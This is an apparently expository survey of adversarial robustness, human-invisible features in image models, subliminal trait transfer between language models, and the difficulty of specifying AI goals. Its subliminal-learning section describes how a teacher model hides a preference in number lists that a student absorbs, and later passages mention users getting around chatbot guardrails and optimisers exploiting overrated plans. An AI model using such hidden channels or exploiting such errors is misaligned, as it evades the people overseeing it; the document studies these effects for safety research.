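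A designer has to choose a limit. With a limit of 0.9, Δ excludes the 9 but also the pale 8, which the network may then misclassify. With a limit of 1.9, Δ includes both, and the network learns to classify the 9 as an 8 unless the training set contains that 9. A limit of 1.5 allows both mistakes.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, show that if a distance measure places a picture closer to a picture from another class than to one from its own, no single limit on distance can separate the changes that matter from those that don't. Ordinary pixel distance has this problem with photographs too. In one ImageNet picture, a change of size 19 is enough to replace a goldfinch with a pineapple, while a random change of the same size is imperceptible.

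### Digits that people relabel

To test this on people, Tramèr and colleagues altered handwritten digits from MNIST. For each digit, a program tried small rotations and shifts to find the closest training digit of another class, then used that digit to guide the alteration. In one case it turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 of the 784 pixels. One researcher also altered 50 digits by eye in an image editor. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

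| Change allowed | Made by | Digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| Any change to a few pixels (about 26 on average) | Program | 55% |
| Up to 0.3 in every pixel | Program | 21% |
| Up to 0.3 in every pixel | Hand | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 in every pixel | Program | 37% |
| Up to 0.4 in every pixel | Hand | 88% |

One network came with a mathematical proof that it would still give at least 87% of test digits their correct original label after any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The proof is sound, but keeping the original label is wrong when the change alters which digit people see. On the program's 100 digits at that limit, the network returned the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade digits, it matched people's labels 12% of the time, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

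Networks trained against larger changes agreed with people less often on the relabelled digits. Even networks trained with limits below 0.1 agreed less often than an undefended network. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reported the same pattern. The undefended network gave the people's new label for only 51% of the relabelled digits at a limit of 0.4, so adversarial training made an existing weakness worse. These percentages are based on few digits, because most of the program's alterations within a per-pixel limit failed.

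Ordinary test scores don't reveal the problem, because the altered digits are missing from the dataset. Many digits that people would recognise lie between the ones it contains. When only the training digits are considered, a limit of 0.3 on the change to each pixel seems to leave plenty of room, since Yang and colleagues found that any two MNIST training digits of different classes differ by at least 0.737 in some pixel.

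A network can then do well by using features that are too robust. In a simple model from Tramèr and colleagues, the true class depends on a measurement that is 0.5 for one class and −0.5 for the other. A second measurement is 1 or −1 and is almost unrelated to the class in general. But it matches the class about 95% of the time in the dataset, because the people who collected the data left out unusual cases. If Δ allows shifts of 0.99, an attacker can reverse the sign of the first measurement but not the second. Robust training therefore favours the second measurement and reaches a robust accuracy of about 95%.

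A robust feature is not always one that people use. In MNIST, the number of strongly inked pixels may be an example. It predicts the digit 8 fairly well and survives pixel changes of 0.4, but nobody would define an 8 by its amount of ink. Also training the networks on rotated and shifted digits made them agree with people more often, but those trained against large pixel changes still did worse than an undefended network.

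### Attacked pictures that people also get wrong

The MNIST limits are much larger than the 8 levels, or about 0.03, that researchers allow on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that even 8 levels can change what people see. Their best network classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test pictures correctly under a strong attack. Three team members and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures that the network got wrong.

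Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of those, most raters chose the same wrong label as the network, for example because the attack had given a horse the features of a dog. The others no longer clearly showed anything. Leaving out all 727 raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

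Assuming people would have correctly classified every picture the network got right, their average accuracy over the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. That assumption is generous to people, but three colleagues are a small sample, and the pictures are tiny.

A separate analysis reached a similar figure. The team trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of computer-generated pictures and fitted a formula to the results. For pictures of perfect quality, it is

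loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. As both grow without limit, the loss falls to 0.48. A second fitted formula, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss, turns this into 89.8%.

The closeness of 89.8% and 90.46% is partly luck. Another formula the team fitted has a final term of 0.52, which the same conversion turns into 86.8%. All these figures also extrapolate far beyond any real network. Reaching human performance would take roughly 10^30 operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. Still, we should expect a limit below 100% if some attacked pictures really do show something else.

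Training may include such pictures too. Bartoldson and colleagues applied the weaker attack used in training to a test picture of a horse, and the result looked like something between a horse and a dog. A network trained on such a picture would have to learn to label it a horse.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) also gives informal evidence from larger pictures. A lecture audience saw two pictures that an attack had altered by at most 8 levels, and chose from a short list of classes. Most of the audience mistook a house for a road and the sea for a mountain, as the network had. With only two pictures and a short list of answers, this doesn't show how often people make such mistakes.

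The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' network first, using its original score of 73.71% rather than the revised 79.49%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks it first on CIFAR-10. Correcting every network's score would be difficult because an attack produces different pictures for each network, so people would have to judge a new set every time.

### Letting a network measure the distance

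Instead of comparing pixels, a designer can try to measure how different two pictures look. A common tool is LPIPS, or Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, which compares the activity inside an image network when it processes each picture. Write φ(x) for the activity in all the layers, rescaled so that large layers don't dominate. The distance is then

d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖,

the ordinary distance between the two lists of numbers.

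To check LPIPS against people, Laidlaw and colleagues showed online participants pairs of pictures, one second each, and collected about 14,000 answers on whether the two were the same or different. When LPIPS used AlexNet, an older image classifier, the average distance for each attack had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people saw a difference. Even an untrained network gave a better measure than pixel distance.

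They then used LPIPS to define Δ for adversarial training. The best resulting network classified 32.5% of pictures correctly under all five attacks in the table above, although it had trained against none of them. The previous best was 12.3%. The new network's accuracy on unaltered pictures was 72.6%, compared with 89.1% for standard training.

This is an improvement, but LPIPS measures what people notice, and people often notice a change without thinking it matters. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) found that people spotted over 80% of pictures altered by up to 8 levels. They would still name most of the objects correctly. A limit on noticeable difference therefore leaves out thick fog and large rotations, which people easily see but disregard.

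A distance that reflected what matters would have to put every picture of a cat closer to other pictures of cats than to pictures of anything else. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because an engineer who had one could take one labelled picture of each class and give any new picture the label of the nearest. The designer would therefore have to solve the classification problem before stating Δ.

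Using a trained network as the measure leads to a regress, because that network may not be robust either. AlexNet was trained in the standard way, which does not favor the features people use. An attacker could look for a tiny change that AlexNet measures as large, which would fall outside Δ, or an obvious change that it measures as small, which would fall inside. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* showed in its dog and bird experiment that a barely visible change can greatly alter a standard network's final representation. LPIPS should be harder to fool because it also compares earlier layers.

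Participants in Laidlaw and colleagues' study judged attacks that stayed within an LPIPS limit, and LPIPS still agreed with their judgments. But those attacks were designed to fool a classifier, not to find where LPIPS and people disagree most. Training the measuring network adversarially might make it more reliable, but that training would need its own Δ. In one version of the method, the network being trained also measures the distance, so Δ changes as the network learns.

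### A rule that people apply without stating it

People have little trouble with most of these cases. In the MNIST study, all 40 participants gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits. At the higher limit, the researcher with the image editor changed what people saw more than twice as often as the program did. The researcher could look at a digit and see whether it had become a 5, but the program needed an explicit rule, and the one the team wrote was much less effective.

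Asking people about every picture would avoid the need for a rule, but it is far too slow for training. Bartoldson and colleagues' raters each spent several days on 5,258 pictures, while their best network trained on altered versions of 500 million pictures. Even a small test needs carefully chosen pictures. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for having people judge altered pictures, rejects a widely used dataset partly because some of its originals already look altered.

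Laidlaw and colleagues say the basic difficulty is that we lack a precise mathematical description of human perception. People can't produce one by introspection, because they see a pale 8 as an 8 without observing the steps that lead to that answer. They can say what the digit is, and perhaps which stroke decided it, but not how much each pixel counted or which other changes would have left their answer the same.

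## Do capable models rely on concepts that people do not perceive or would not endorse?

Some capable models rely on patterns that experts can't see in the same data. Experts may welcome such a pattern once they understand it, as chess grandmasters did with plans from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game. They would object if a model diagnosed disease using others, such as traces of a patient's race in a chest X-ray. Researchers disagree about whether more capable models will come to share people's concepts.

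### Seeing a feature and accepting its use

A person perceives a feature if they can pick it out in the input. A person endorses it if, after learning what it is, they would accept its use for the task. Perception comes in degrees, since people respond very slightly even to the changes that fool image classifiers. Either can occur without the other:

| | People would endorse the use | People would not endorse the use |
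|---|---|---|
| **People perceive the feature** | Blood vessels in a photograph of the retina, as a guide to blood pressure | Doctors' ink marks around a skin lesion, as a sign of cancer |
| **People do not perceive it** | Chess plans that AlphaZero found and grandmasters partly learned | Traces of race in a chest X-ray, as a guide to diagnosis |

Ink marks misled the skin classifier that D'Amour and colleagues describe. *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, a review of bias in medical AI, gives a similar example of models that predicted pneumonia by learning where an X-ray was taken. Anyone told about either shortcut can see at once why it is a bad one.

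Whether people would endorse a model's use of a feature depends on the task as well as the feature. A doctor might accept using a patient's sex to estimate heart risk but not to decide whether an X-ray shows a broken rib. An unfamiliar feature is also not necessarily bad, since Quine expected science to stop relying on the human sense of similarity as it developed.

### Race in medical images

Radiologists have generally assumed that a medical image doesn't reveal the patient's race. To test this, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained standard networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, CT scans and mammograms. They measured success by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). For Black patients, AUC is the chance that the network gives a higher "Black" score to a random Black patient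 than to a random patient of another race. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1.

The networks reached 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. The chest X-ray networks also worked well at hospitals that had supplied none of their training images. Gichoya and colleagues then checked whether simpler differences between the groups could explain these results.

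| Information available to the model | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build combined | 0.64–0.65 |
| Chest X-ray | over 0.95 |
| Chest X-ray with the brightest parts, such as bone, dimmed | 0.945–0.960 |

More than one part of the image carried the information. In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) divided each chest X-ray into nine squares. Blanking out any one square left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91, and a network given only the top middle square still reached 0.88. Networks also did well after a filter reduced the images to fine detail that radiologists could no longer recognise as X-rays.

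These checks don't show that the networks detect anything biological. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites later work that predicted race from only the number of pixels at each level of grey, and a finding that technical settings, such as the direction of the X-ray view, contribute a good deal. *RadDiff* (2026), which uses AI to describe in words how two sets of X-rays differ, also attributes most of the ability to predict race to non-biological causes. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks given ultrasound videos of the heart predicted age and sex well but race much less accurately, and the race predictions didn't carry over well between institutions.

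Gichoya and colleagues found that their networks still recognised race when all the images came from one hospital or one type of machine. The signal is probably a mixture of many weak clues that nobody has fully separated.

### Does a diagnostic model use what it could learn about race?

A network that can be trained to predict race may not use race when it diagnoses disease. Banerjee and colleagues trained a network only to detect disease, froze it, and trained a new final layer to predict race from the frozen network's internal numbers. The new layer reached an AUC of 0.80 to 0.86, so those numbers contained information about race. But Sutariya and Petersen note that disease networks in another study contained about as much of this information as a network trained on everyday photographs. Much of it may therefore be present in any image network without affecting the diagnosis.

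In Sutariya and Petersen's own disease networks, the AUC for predicting race was only 0.64. They had used one frontal X-ray per patient and taken other precautions to reduce such shortcuts. Cropping the images to the lungs lowered the AUC for race at a second hospital from 0.623 to 0.593, while the AUC for diagnosis barely changed, from 0.742 to 0.738. By contrast, Trafton's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* reports MIT research suggesting that models do use race, sex and age as shortcuts.

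Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*. No model differed significantly between race groups in how well it ranked patients with a disease above those without it. But false-alarm rates differed significantly between race groups for 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other, with median gaps of 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 X-rays that didn't show the disease.

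Both findings can be true because a model classifies a patient as ill when the score passes a threshold that is the same for everyone. If every score in one group were 0.1 higher, the order of patients within the group would stay the same, but more healthy people would pass the threshold. The pattern also appeared in models built on a network with random, untrained parameters, so it doesn't require an image network that has learned to recognise race. Hospitals could reduce the gap without retraining the model by examining the threshold for each group.

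People can detect the effects of a feature they can't see if someone has recorded the right information and thinks to compare the groups. Lotfinia and colleagues found unequal errors this way, by comparing thousands of results with patients' records. Their finding also qualifies a warning by Banerjee and colleagues that if a model used race to misclassify every Black patient, radiologists looking at the same images wouldn't be able to tell. That warning holds for radiologists looking at one image at a time.

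### Sex and heart risk in the retina

Photographs of the retina also contain information that doctors hadn't known was there. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on images from 284,335 patients. The networks predicted a patient's sex with an AUC of 0.97 in each of two separate test groups, of 12,026 and 999 patients. In the larger group, their age predictions were off by 3.26 years on average, compared with 7.06 for always guessing the mean age.

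The networks also estimated systolic blood pressure with an average error of about 11 mmHg, compared with 15 for guessing the mean. They predicted serious heart problems within five years with an AUC of 0.70, close to the 0.72 of SCORE, a standard risk calculator. Only 150 patients in that comparison went on to have such a problem, so the comparison is imprecise.

Poplin and colleagues trained smaller networks that highlight the parts of an image they rely on. Ophthalmologists examined 100 of the highlighted images without knowing what the networks were predicting. The networks highlighted the blood vessels when predicting blood pressure, age and smoking, which makes medical sense. When predicting sex, they mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Doctors routinely look at the optic disc, but the highlighting doesn't show which property of it differs between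 men and women.

Some signals that experts miss could help patients. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* describes networks that predicted from knee X-rays how much pain patients felt. These predictions could help reduce otherwise unexplained racial disparities in pain.

### Chess plans that grandmasters could learn

The best evidence that people can learn a model's unfamiliar concepts comes from chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for concepts that don't appear in human play. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, and that direction can be written as a list of numbers, v. Multiplying v entry by entry with the activity z for a chess position and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the position shows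 the concept.

AlphaZero searches through many possible continuations before it moves. The researchers took positions where it chose one continuation over a clearly worse one, and looked for a concept that could explain the choice:

minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

Here z⁺ₜ is the activity after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is the activity after t moves of the worse line. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, so minimising it keeps the concept simple. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as losing a piece, the inequality reverses.

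Many of the resulting directions represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To find useful ones, the researchers trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept and checked whether it then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. This test removed 97.6% of the directions. They then tried to rebuild each remaining direction from the network's activity during AlphaZero's own games and during games by top human players. They kept only the directions they could rebuild more accurately from AlphaZero's games, which removed 27.1% of those left.

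Four grandmasters then attempted puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each grandmaster had only 12 or 16 puzzles per round, so the fourth grandmaster's gain amounts to a single puzzle. Together, the four solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the teaching and 24 of 52 after it. All four received the same kind of teaching, so the study had no comparison group to show whether the second set of puzzles was easier. The results suggest that the grandmasters learned something, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

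The grandmasters' comments support this reading. In one position, a grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square, while AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move and then retreated it to that square. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king enough to make a queen sacrifice possible later, an idea the grandmaster called "clever". Other plans were harder to learn. For one concept that involved valuing space above material, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in the first round but missed it in the second.

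Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero and human chess players differ partly because they have different priors. People learn rules, such as bringing the king to safety early, that affect which ideas they consider in a position, while AlphaZero was not taught any such rules.

The grandmasters could endorse the new plans because chess has an agreed goal, and they could check whether a plan helped to win. A doctor who learned exactly how a network recognises race would still have to decide whether a diagnosis should depend on race. The study also favoured teachable concepts, because it kept only those that another network had already learned from examples. It can't show how many useful concepts were too difficult for people and never reached the grandmasters.

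### Numbers that pass on a love of owls

In the chess study the researchers set out to pass on a concept. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pass a trait to another through data that seems to have nothing to do with it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the procedure:

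1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls.
2. Ask it to continue lists of numbers, and discard any answer that contains something other than numbers.
3. Train a "student", which starts as a copy of the same base model, on the remaining lists without mentioning owls.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often answers "owl", although a person reading the training data would find only numbers. Similarly, a person looking at the pictures in the relabelling experiment would find only wrong labels.

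Researchers have disagreed about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed it to LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, a common training shortcut that leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them. The addition's "rank" limits how many independent ways it can change the model. Nief and colleagues found that the trait passed on best at intermediate ranks and not at all when they trained every parameter. Whether the student showed the trait also depended on context. In one case, its answers contained the word "wolf" 50.4% of the time with the instructions used in training but only 12.9% without them, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model.

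Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison but chose the best step size for each rank. The peak at middle ranks disappeared, and lower ranks worked better. With 25,800 lists from a teacher that favoured cats, a student with a rank-1 LoRA addition named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with every parameter trained. Penalties that keep the parameters small also strengthened the effect, as did more data, so LoRA itself wasn't essential.

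Engineers use such limits, known as regularisation, to steer a model towards simpler solutions. Here they strengthened hidden influences, though one might expect them to do the opposite. Feng and colleagues suggest that adopting the teacher's preference may be a simple way to reproduce the teacher's numbers. If so, a simplicity prior can favour a feature that people can't see, as it does in Tsipras and colleagues' example of many weak measurements.

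### Does the student need the same starting model?

Cloud and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect traits to transfer from a teacher model to a student that starts with the same parameters. Under suitable conditions, a small training step towards the teacher's outputs also moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. They found no transfer between models that had started from different parameters. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also argues that transfer requires a shared start, because only models with a shared start connect the same trait to the same changes in their output.

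*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this by changing one thing at a time. It measured how much more probability a student gave the target animal, compared with students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher (the comparison students). The table shows how often a student gave the animal more probability than every comparison student, and by how much in those cases. The first four rows use versions of Pythia, a small language model, and the last pairs Pythia with OLMo, a model with a different design.

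| Teacher and student | Runs above every comparison | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

Every row shows more transfer than chance, so transfer doesn't require a shared starting model. But without one, the effect is usually very small. The hidden signal mostly affects only models closely related to the one that produced it, much as brittle features from a network trained on labels are of little use to other kinds of training.

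Part of the signal is how often each number comes first in the teacher's answers. Tang and colleagues made new lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. These lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in three versions of Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. People could easily calculate these frequencies, but nothing about them would suggest an animal.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of how the preference passes from teacher to student. They found that the instruction to love owls acts much like adding one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the teacher's internal activity, and that the student learns to imitate this vector. This would help to explain why models related to the teacher learn best, since the same numbers could represent something quite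 different in another model.

### Do capable learners converge on the same concepts?

If all good learners ended up with the same concepts, unfamiliar features would be a temporary problem. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has argued for something close to this, the natural abstraction hypothesis. Most details of a physical system don't affect things far away from it. The temperature and pressure of a gas in a tank, for example, matter much more to anyone outside than the path of each molecule, which hardly matters at all. Any learner that has to predict the world with limited resources should therefore keep the same few summaries. The hypothesis predicts that capable models will have concepts such as "tree" and "temperature" for the same reasons people do.

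Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, has conjectured that as models become more capable, their concepts first become more like people's and then less so. In his account, very weak models are easy to understand because they do little, somewhat stronger ones have confused concepts, and models near human ability have clear concepts that people recognise. Beyond that level, he expects the concepts to become increasingly alien. Olah's conjecture and Wentworth's hypothesis predict much the same thing up to human ability, so testing one against the other requires models that exceed it.

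Schut and colleagues cite earlier work that found human-like chess concepts in AlphaZero, but they also found plans that strong players hadn't considered. Grandmasters could learn some of these plans, so they weren't wholly alien. Chess is a narrow domain with fixed rules, so AlphaZero may be a poor guide to models that handle a wider range of tasks.

Most of the measurements concern a related idea. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that as networks improve, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. Their main evidence is that larger models agree more about which things are similar. For example, if a vision model treats photographs of a dog and a wolf as similar, a large language model is likely to treat the corresponding captions as similar too.

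Gröger and colleagues challenged these measurements in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer models allow 144 comparisons, while two 48-layer models allow 2,304, so larger models have more chances to match by luck. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues measured how similar the models would look if there were no real correspondence between them.

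According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend then largely disappeared for measures that compare whole sets of distances, but remained for measures that compare only which items are nearest neighbours. Suppose one model puts a dog at distance 1 from a wolf and 2 from a cat, while another puts it at 1 and 10. The wolf is the dog's nearest neighbour in both models, but the distance to the cat is very different.

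The correction is disputed. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that correcting the best match over all layers can make the broader trend disappear, so they consider the question of global convergence still open. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what models converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that agreement between models wouldn't prove that there is a single reality behind it, since the models may share only a statistical summary of similar data.

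Models could also converge with one another on concepts that people lack, because separately trained networks often share brittle features to which people give almost no weight. Direct comparisons with people are more relevant, and their results are mixed. Training partly on unlabelled pictures brought Chang Ortega and colleagues' networks closer to people, but Caglar and colleagues still found differences in every family of networks they tested.

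The best-supported conclusion is that capable models often agree about which things are most alike, and that many of their broad groupings match people's. Many other features with no human counterpart could still affect a model's answers.

### What an explanation would have to leave out

Such features limit how well anyone can explain a model, because a faithful explanation has to include them even though people can't understand them. In the example of two Gaussian clouds, the second measurement contributed 4 of the standard classifier's total score of 5 for a typical input of the positive class. If people could see only the first measurement, an explanation they could understand would leave out four-fifths of the score.

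To get tidier results, some explanation methods favor explanations that look natural to people. Ilyas and colleagues warn that this preference hides features the model relies on.

Highlighting the parts of an image that influenced a prediction is a common compromise, but it often explains little. The map of the retina highlighted the optic disc but did not show what distinguishes men from women there. Gichoya and colleagues made similar maps for race, and when they covered the highlighted areas, the AUC was still at least 0.67. Even if these maps were perfectly accurate, they could still give a doctor no reason to trust or reject the prediction.

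However, people can come to find new concepts meaningful. The grandmasters learned ideas that had seemed unnatural to them, so an explanation can sometimes teach a new concept instead of translating it into a familiar one. But this takes time even for experts, and the four grandmasters still disagreed with AlphaZero on more than half of the new puzzles after studying its solutions. A model may use thousands of features, and few of them will have a clear test of whether they are worth learning.

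People can also learn useful facts about a model without understanding its features. Lotfinia and colleagues found which patients received more false alarms, and Tang and colleagues found that number frequencies could pass on a preference. Facts like these can justify changing a threshold or rejecting a dataset, but they don't explain why the model gave a particular answer.

The remaining option is to change the features the model relies on, for instance by adversarial training. An explanation in familiar terms can then be more faithful, but it describes a different model, which is often less accurate.

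## What does the argument imply for specifying what an AI system should do?

An AI system could learn different goals from the same examples of good behaviour, much as a classifier could learn to use different features from the same labelled pictures. Someone therefore has to add a preference among the goals that fit the examples. People can write much of that preference in ordinary sentences for a language model, though nobody has managed this for vision. In experiments from 2026, however, a few contrary training examples overrode written principles.

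### Labels, ratings and intentions

People recognise a cat with a skill they can use but can't describe, so they convey it to a network through labelled pictures. They can't fully describe how they want an AI system to behave either, so developers rely on demonstrations, sample answers and ratings. The parallel runs as follows:

| Recognising pictures | Behaving as people intend |
|---|---|
| Labelled pictures | Demonstrations, sample answers and ratings |
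| A feature that people use, such as an animal's shape | The quality that raters mean to reward, such as being right |
| A brittle feature that also predicts the label | A habit that also earns good ratings, such as sounding sure |
| The perturbation set Δ | A statement of which differences between situations should not matter |
| An adversarial example | A situation in which the habit and the intended quality come apart |

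Applied to behaviour, the narrow claim implies that training examples alone give no reason to prefer the intended goal to another goal that fits them equally well. Sometimes the wrong goal fits better, as when raters can't check every fact and an assistant that always sounds sure may earn higher ratings than one that admits doubt. Similarly, the most accurate classifier in Tsipras and colleagues' construction is not robust.

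Stanislav Fort, who co-designed the "ensemble everything everywhere" defence, argued in 2024 that adversarial vision is a small version of the alignment problem. In both cases, people try to transfer a function that exists only in their heads, and the copy agrees with the original almost everywhere. Ordinary tests measure typical agreement, so they miss disagreements that are too rare to find by chance. These disagreements are still easy to find on purpose, because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of them. Fort compared adversarial training to the guardrails on chatbots, which users regularly get around, since both deal with bad behaviour case by case. He saw vision as a place to practise because it at least has clear benchmarks.

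*Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues in which ordinary tests missed a network's errors. The network had to tell apart points on two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3. After training on a million points, it made no errors on ten million new ones. But its boundary was an ellipsoid with most of its axes wrong, so parts of it lay inside the smaller sphere or outside the larger one. The network therefore misclassified some points of exactly the kind it had trained on.

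Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, read Ilyas and colleagues in a similar way in 2019. He thought that overfitting would explain less as datasets grew, and that adversarial examples would persist because networks use features that people don't. He suggested the term "fragile correlation" for a pattern that holds on new data from the same source but fails elsewhere. On this reading, an AI system that goes wrong in an unfamiliar situation may still have learned from its examples very well.

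### A disagreement about squiggles

Rare errors matter more when a system searches for plans that score well. Suppose a learned function overrates one plan in a million. Someone who checks 10,000 ordinary plans has a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong. A system that searches a billion plans will come across about a thousand overrated ones. Because it picks the plan with the highest score, it may well pick one of those, just as an attacker would, even if nobody intends any harm.

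In 2018, one of the main disagreements between the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano was whether training can remove such errors. Zack M. Davis quotes their exchange in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever it learned from human labels: inputs that look typical but on which the learned function departs from what the labellers meant. He didn't think more computing power would remove them. He also thought that any optimiser strong enough to follow a detailed human boundary would be too powerful for people to assume it was neutral, as they can with gradient descent.

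Christiano guessed that the squiggles remain because classifying every slightly altered picture correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them correctly. He thought adversarial training would probably work with a large enough network and enough data, and he asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

Davis, who calls his own eyes "inexpert", leaned towards Christiano in 2024, mainly because Gaziv and colleagues found that image changes aimed at a robust network can also change what people see. Bartoldson and colleagues' fitted formula also supports Christiano's view, though it implies that human-level robustness would take an impractical amount of computing. Yudkowsky had also predicted, more specifically, that nobody would have a competitive method without squiggles by the time people were trying to build human-level AI from machine learning. He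 has been right so far about image classifiers. The robust networks need more computing and are less accurate on ordinary pictures, and Salvatore and colleagues found that even the best of them classify static as animals with high confidence.

Christiano may be right about pictures, but Wei Dai, in a reply to Davis, doubted that adversarial training would transfer to values, because it needs two things that values lack. The first is a description of what the attacker may do. For pictures, that is Δ, even if Δ is badly chosen. For an AI system that can rearrange the world to score well, it's unclear what to exclude. The second is a correct label for every altered input. Researchers assume that a picture close to a labelled cat is still a cat, but nobody has a measure of distance under which similar states of the world are always about equally good. People could judge each state directly, but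 that would be slow, and human judgement may have adversarial examples of its own.

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who has broken many published defences, listed further difficulties in a 2024 talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. An attack on an image classifier maximises a known loss. For language models, nobody has a function that equals 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise, and an attacker would need a smooth version to search efficiently. Researchers use substitutes, such as the probability that the answer opens with an agreeable phrase, but a defence that passes such a test may still fail against a differently worded request. Text is also made of separate words, so an attacker can't change it gradually the way they can change pixel values.

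Carlini worried more about how to check whether a defence works. A good test is straightforward in principle for images, yet he broke an image defence from a leading security conference by changing one character of the evaluation code, which cut its accuracy under attack to 5%. He said he could judge an image defence in two days but knew of nobody who could do the same for a language model. He acknowledged that text has far fewer dimensions than images and might be easier to defend, but said people might not be able to tell whether they had succeeded.

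### Why behaviour does not reveal goals

An obvious way round the lack of labels is to watch what people do and work out what they want, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this can't work without further assumptions. Their argument is the closest formal parallel to the narrow claim, and it uses three objects:

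- A policy π gives the action that a person takes in every situation.
- A reward function R gives each action in each situation a value from −1 to 1, according to how much the person wants it.
- A planner p turns any reward function into a policy. It represents all of the person's good sense, biases and mistakes.

A planner p and a reward function R together explain the behaviour described by a policy π if p(R) = π. The first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. So even someone who knew what a person would do in every possible situation could not rule out any goal from that knowledge alone.

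Suppose a woman, Ana, eats salad at lunch and cake in the evening every day. In this table, "well" means choosing the option with the highest reward, and "badly" means choosing the one with the lowest.

| What Ana wants | How she chooses | What a helper with this theory would serve |
|---|---|---|
| Salad at both meals | Well at lunch, badly in the evening | Salad, then salad |
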